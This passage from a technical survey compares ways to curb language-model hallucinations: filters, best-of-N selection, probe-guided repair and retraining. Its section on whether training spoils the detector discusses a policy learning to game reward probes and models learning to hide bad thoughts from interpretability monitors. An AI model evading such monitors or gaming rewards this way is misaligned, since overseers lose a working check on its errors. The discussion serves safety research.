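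The filter's clearer advantage is that a developer can adjust its threshold at any time to suit a medical product or a trivia game. Retraining *TruthRL* with different rewards for abstaining gave less control, changing its coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings.

Anyone who retrains a generator has to check its filter again. Training for accuracy often made a model's own confidence less informative, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, though fitting a new probe to the trained model largely avoided the loss. Stronger models can also make errors that are harder to catch. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a standard set of programming tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

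### Choosing the best of several answers

*Best-of-N selection*, in which a detector picks one of N answers to the same question, falls between filtering and retraining. The generator's weights stay the same, but the system can give a right answer when the first attempt was wrong.

Iyengar gives a formula for a system that picks at random from the answers the detector accepts and abstains if it accepts none. Let a be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all. The probability of submitting a right answer is

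(a/s) · [1 − (1 − s)^N]

For the detector in the first example, a = 0.81 and s = 0.82. The success rate is 81% with one attempt and 95.6% with up to two. With more attempts, it approaches a/s, or 98.8%, because 1.2% of accepted answers are wrong.

That calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. Suppose instead that the model always gets 900 questions right and always gets the other 100 wrong, with a new wrong answer each time. Extra attempts recover right answers that the detector rejected by mistake, but they also give the detector more chances to accept a wrong answer.

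| Attempts per question | Right answers released | Wrong answers released | Wrong among released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 891 | 19 | 2.1% |
| 10 | 900 | 65 | 6.7% |

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) found that in mathematics, the more attempts a model needed before a checker accepted one of its answers, the more often a closer check showed that the accepted answer was wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) adds that if a wrong answer does enough harm, the best number of attempts is zero.

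Adding more judges doesn't always help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to a set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judge models. On those problems, a majority vote of nine judgements was no better than a single judgement. On GPQA's science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, voting raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

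A detector also often fails to pick a correct answer when the generator has produced one. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) took mathematics problems that GPT-4o-mini had answered incorrectly and sampled ten new answers to each. For 56.4% of the problems, at least one new answer was correct. Choosing the answer with the lowest average error score from the detector solved 31.8% of the problems, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote among the answers.

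If developers fine-tune the generator on the selected answers, it then needs to write only one answer instead of several. Chen and colleagues did this for one baseline, using the most factual of eight answers. Retraining can also improve results more than selection does when good outputs are rare. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) used the same signal for filtering and for training in agents that act on what they see. Filtering raised the success rate by about 5%, while training produced gains of over 40% compared with the filter. Those agents could learn by practising a task, but practice is less likely to help a model with a fact it has never seen.

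For factual text, the best reported gains from retraining are also large. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on preference pairs with true-or-false labels and cut its hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%.

### Repairing doubtful claims

A system can also repair a doubtful claim instead of withholding it. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, combined detection, repair and retraining in one system. They work at Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, and used the model Gemma-3-12B. The system works like this:

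1. As the model writes, one probe marks where each checkable claim begins and ends, and another estimates whether the claim is false.
2. If a claim looks false, the system asks the model in a separate prompt to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. During training, one probe scores retractions and another scores corrections. The reward is that score multiplied by ratings of readability and relevance from the original model.
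4. In use, the model writes 32 possible repairs, takes a majority vote on whether to retract or correct, and keeps the repair of that kind with the highest score.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, supplied the labels for training the probes. Using it to compute the rewards for the first 300 training steps would have cost an estimated $344,000, whereas computing them with probes cost about $3,800.

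The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. For every 100 false claims in the original model's answers, that means 58 fewer:

- **10 from the policy itself.** The trained model made fewer false claims even without the probes or repairs.
- **35 from placing corrections in the text.** After a correction, the model made fewer false claims in the rest of the answer.
- **13 from the repairs.** This is the number of false claims resolved, minus any new errors that the repairs introduced.

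Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The original model already achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and its own corrections placed in the text. The policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so its 10-point improvement did not come from saying less.

Many errors still got through, because the monitoring probes caught only 56% of the trained policy's false claims and the policy mishandled 42% of those caught. Repeated corrections occasionally made the rest of an answer degenerate. The final measurement used much the same Gemini procedure as the training labels, so it may contain the same mistakes.

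### Whether training spoils the detector

The reward probes read the internal activity of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the policy's text. If they read the policy's own activity, the policy could raise its reward by changing how it represents a false correction internally, without changing its text. With a frozen copy, the policy can affect the score only through what it writes. It could still find wording that the probes wrongly reward, which is one reason for the readability and relevance ratings. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) also freezes its detector during training, so that the reward function stays the same while the agents change.

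Some researchers object to any training of this kind. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "the most forbidden technique". These researchers worry that penalising bad thoughts teaches a model to have them in a form the detector can't pick up, so that developers lose both the improvement and a working detector. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* replies that such methods might be very helpful for safety, and that only research can settle whether they are. A commenter on that essay wants developers to keep these tools out of training so that the tools remain an independent test.

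Prasad and colleagues found no sign of damage in their experiment. After training, the reward probes chose repairs equally well whether they read the policy's activity or the original model's, so a developer needs to run only one model in deployment. But that comparison came from a single run, training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers acknowledge that more optimisation might teach the policy to evade the probes. The monitoring probes were tested less severely, because the reward never depended on them.

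Keeping a detector out of the generator's training protects it from being optimised against, but the detector can still fail if training changes the generator's errors. The probe that Wen and colleagues tried on misleading programs was not used to train the generator, yet it did hardly better than guessing.

### Moving to a new kind of question

Both approaches can fail on unfamiliar questions, as the negative scores on NQ-Open show. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (Bhandari, M R and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on TriviaQA and tested them on other datasets. For Gemma-2-2B, an ordinary probe's AUROC fell from 0.77 on TriviaQA to 0.54 on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The probe may have learned clues, such as answer length, that correlate with correctness in one dataset but not in another.

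To remove those clues, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to say whether the added word was correct. Right and wrong answers appeared equally often with each word, so length or style alone couldn't predict the label. This raised the AUROC on PopQA to 0.65, with almost no loss on TriviaQA. Across three small models and two new datasets, the new probe beat the ordinary one in five of six cases.

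Varied training data helps too. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes trained on one of five kinds of true and false statements worked on the other four but did poorly on sycophantic lies. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them.

A filter is easier to repair than a retrained generator when it fails in a new field. Terven and colleagues needed only 500 labelled questions to calibrate their filter, and a developer could recalibrate a filter with labelled questions from the new field. However, a filter with an AUROC of 0.54, which is close to chance, would need to be retrained.

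### What each method costs to run

A retrained generator uses no more compute per answer than the original, provided its answers are no longer. With a fixed generator, a linear probe on the generator's activity adds almost no compute. Terven and colleagues' selector needs an extra pass over each finished answer, and semantic entropy needs several sampled answers. Best-of-N multiplies the compute used for writing by N, although the system can use less by stopping at the first accepted answer. In Iyengar's programming tests, stopping early saved 5–25% of the budget with about the same success. Goodfire's system writes its 32 candidates only for flagged claims, which are much shorter than whole answers.

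Filtering also works on a generator that the developer can't retrain, such as a commercial model available only through a website. *Grounding Probes* (2026) showed that a probe can detect unsupported text from the internal activity of a model that reads the text but didn't write it, though the probe was weakest on summaries. Obeso and colleagues found that the AUROC of probes fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when they were used on another model's text. The probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because the smaller model reading it hadn't learned the facts.
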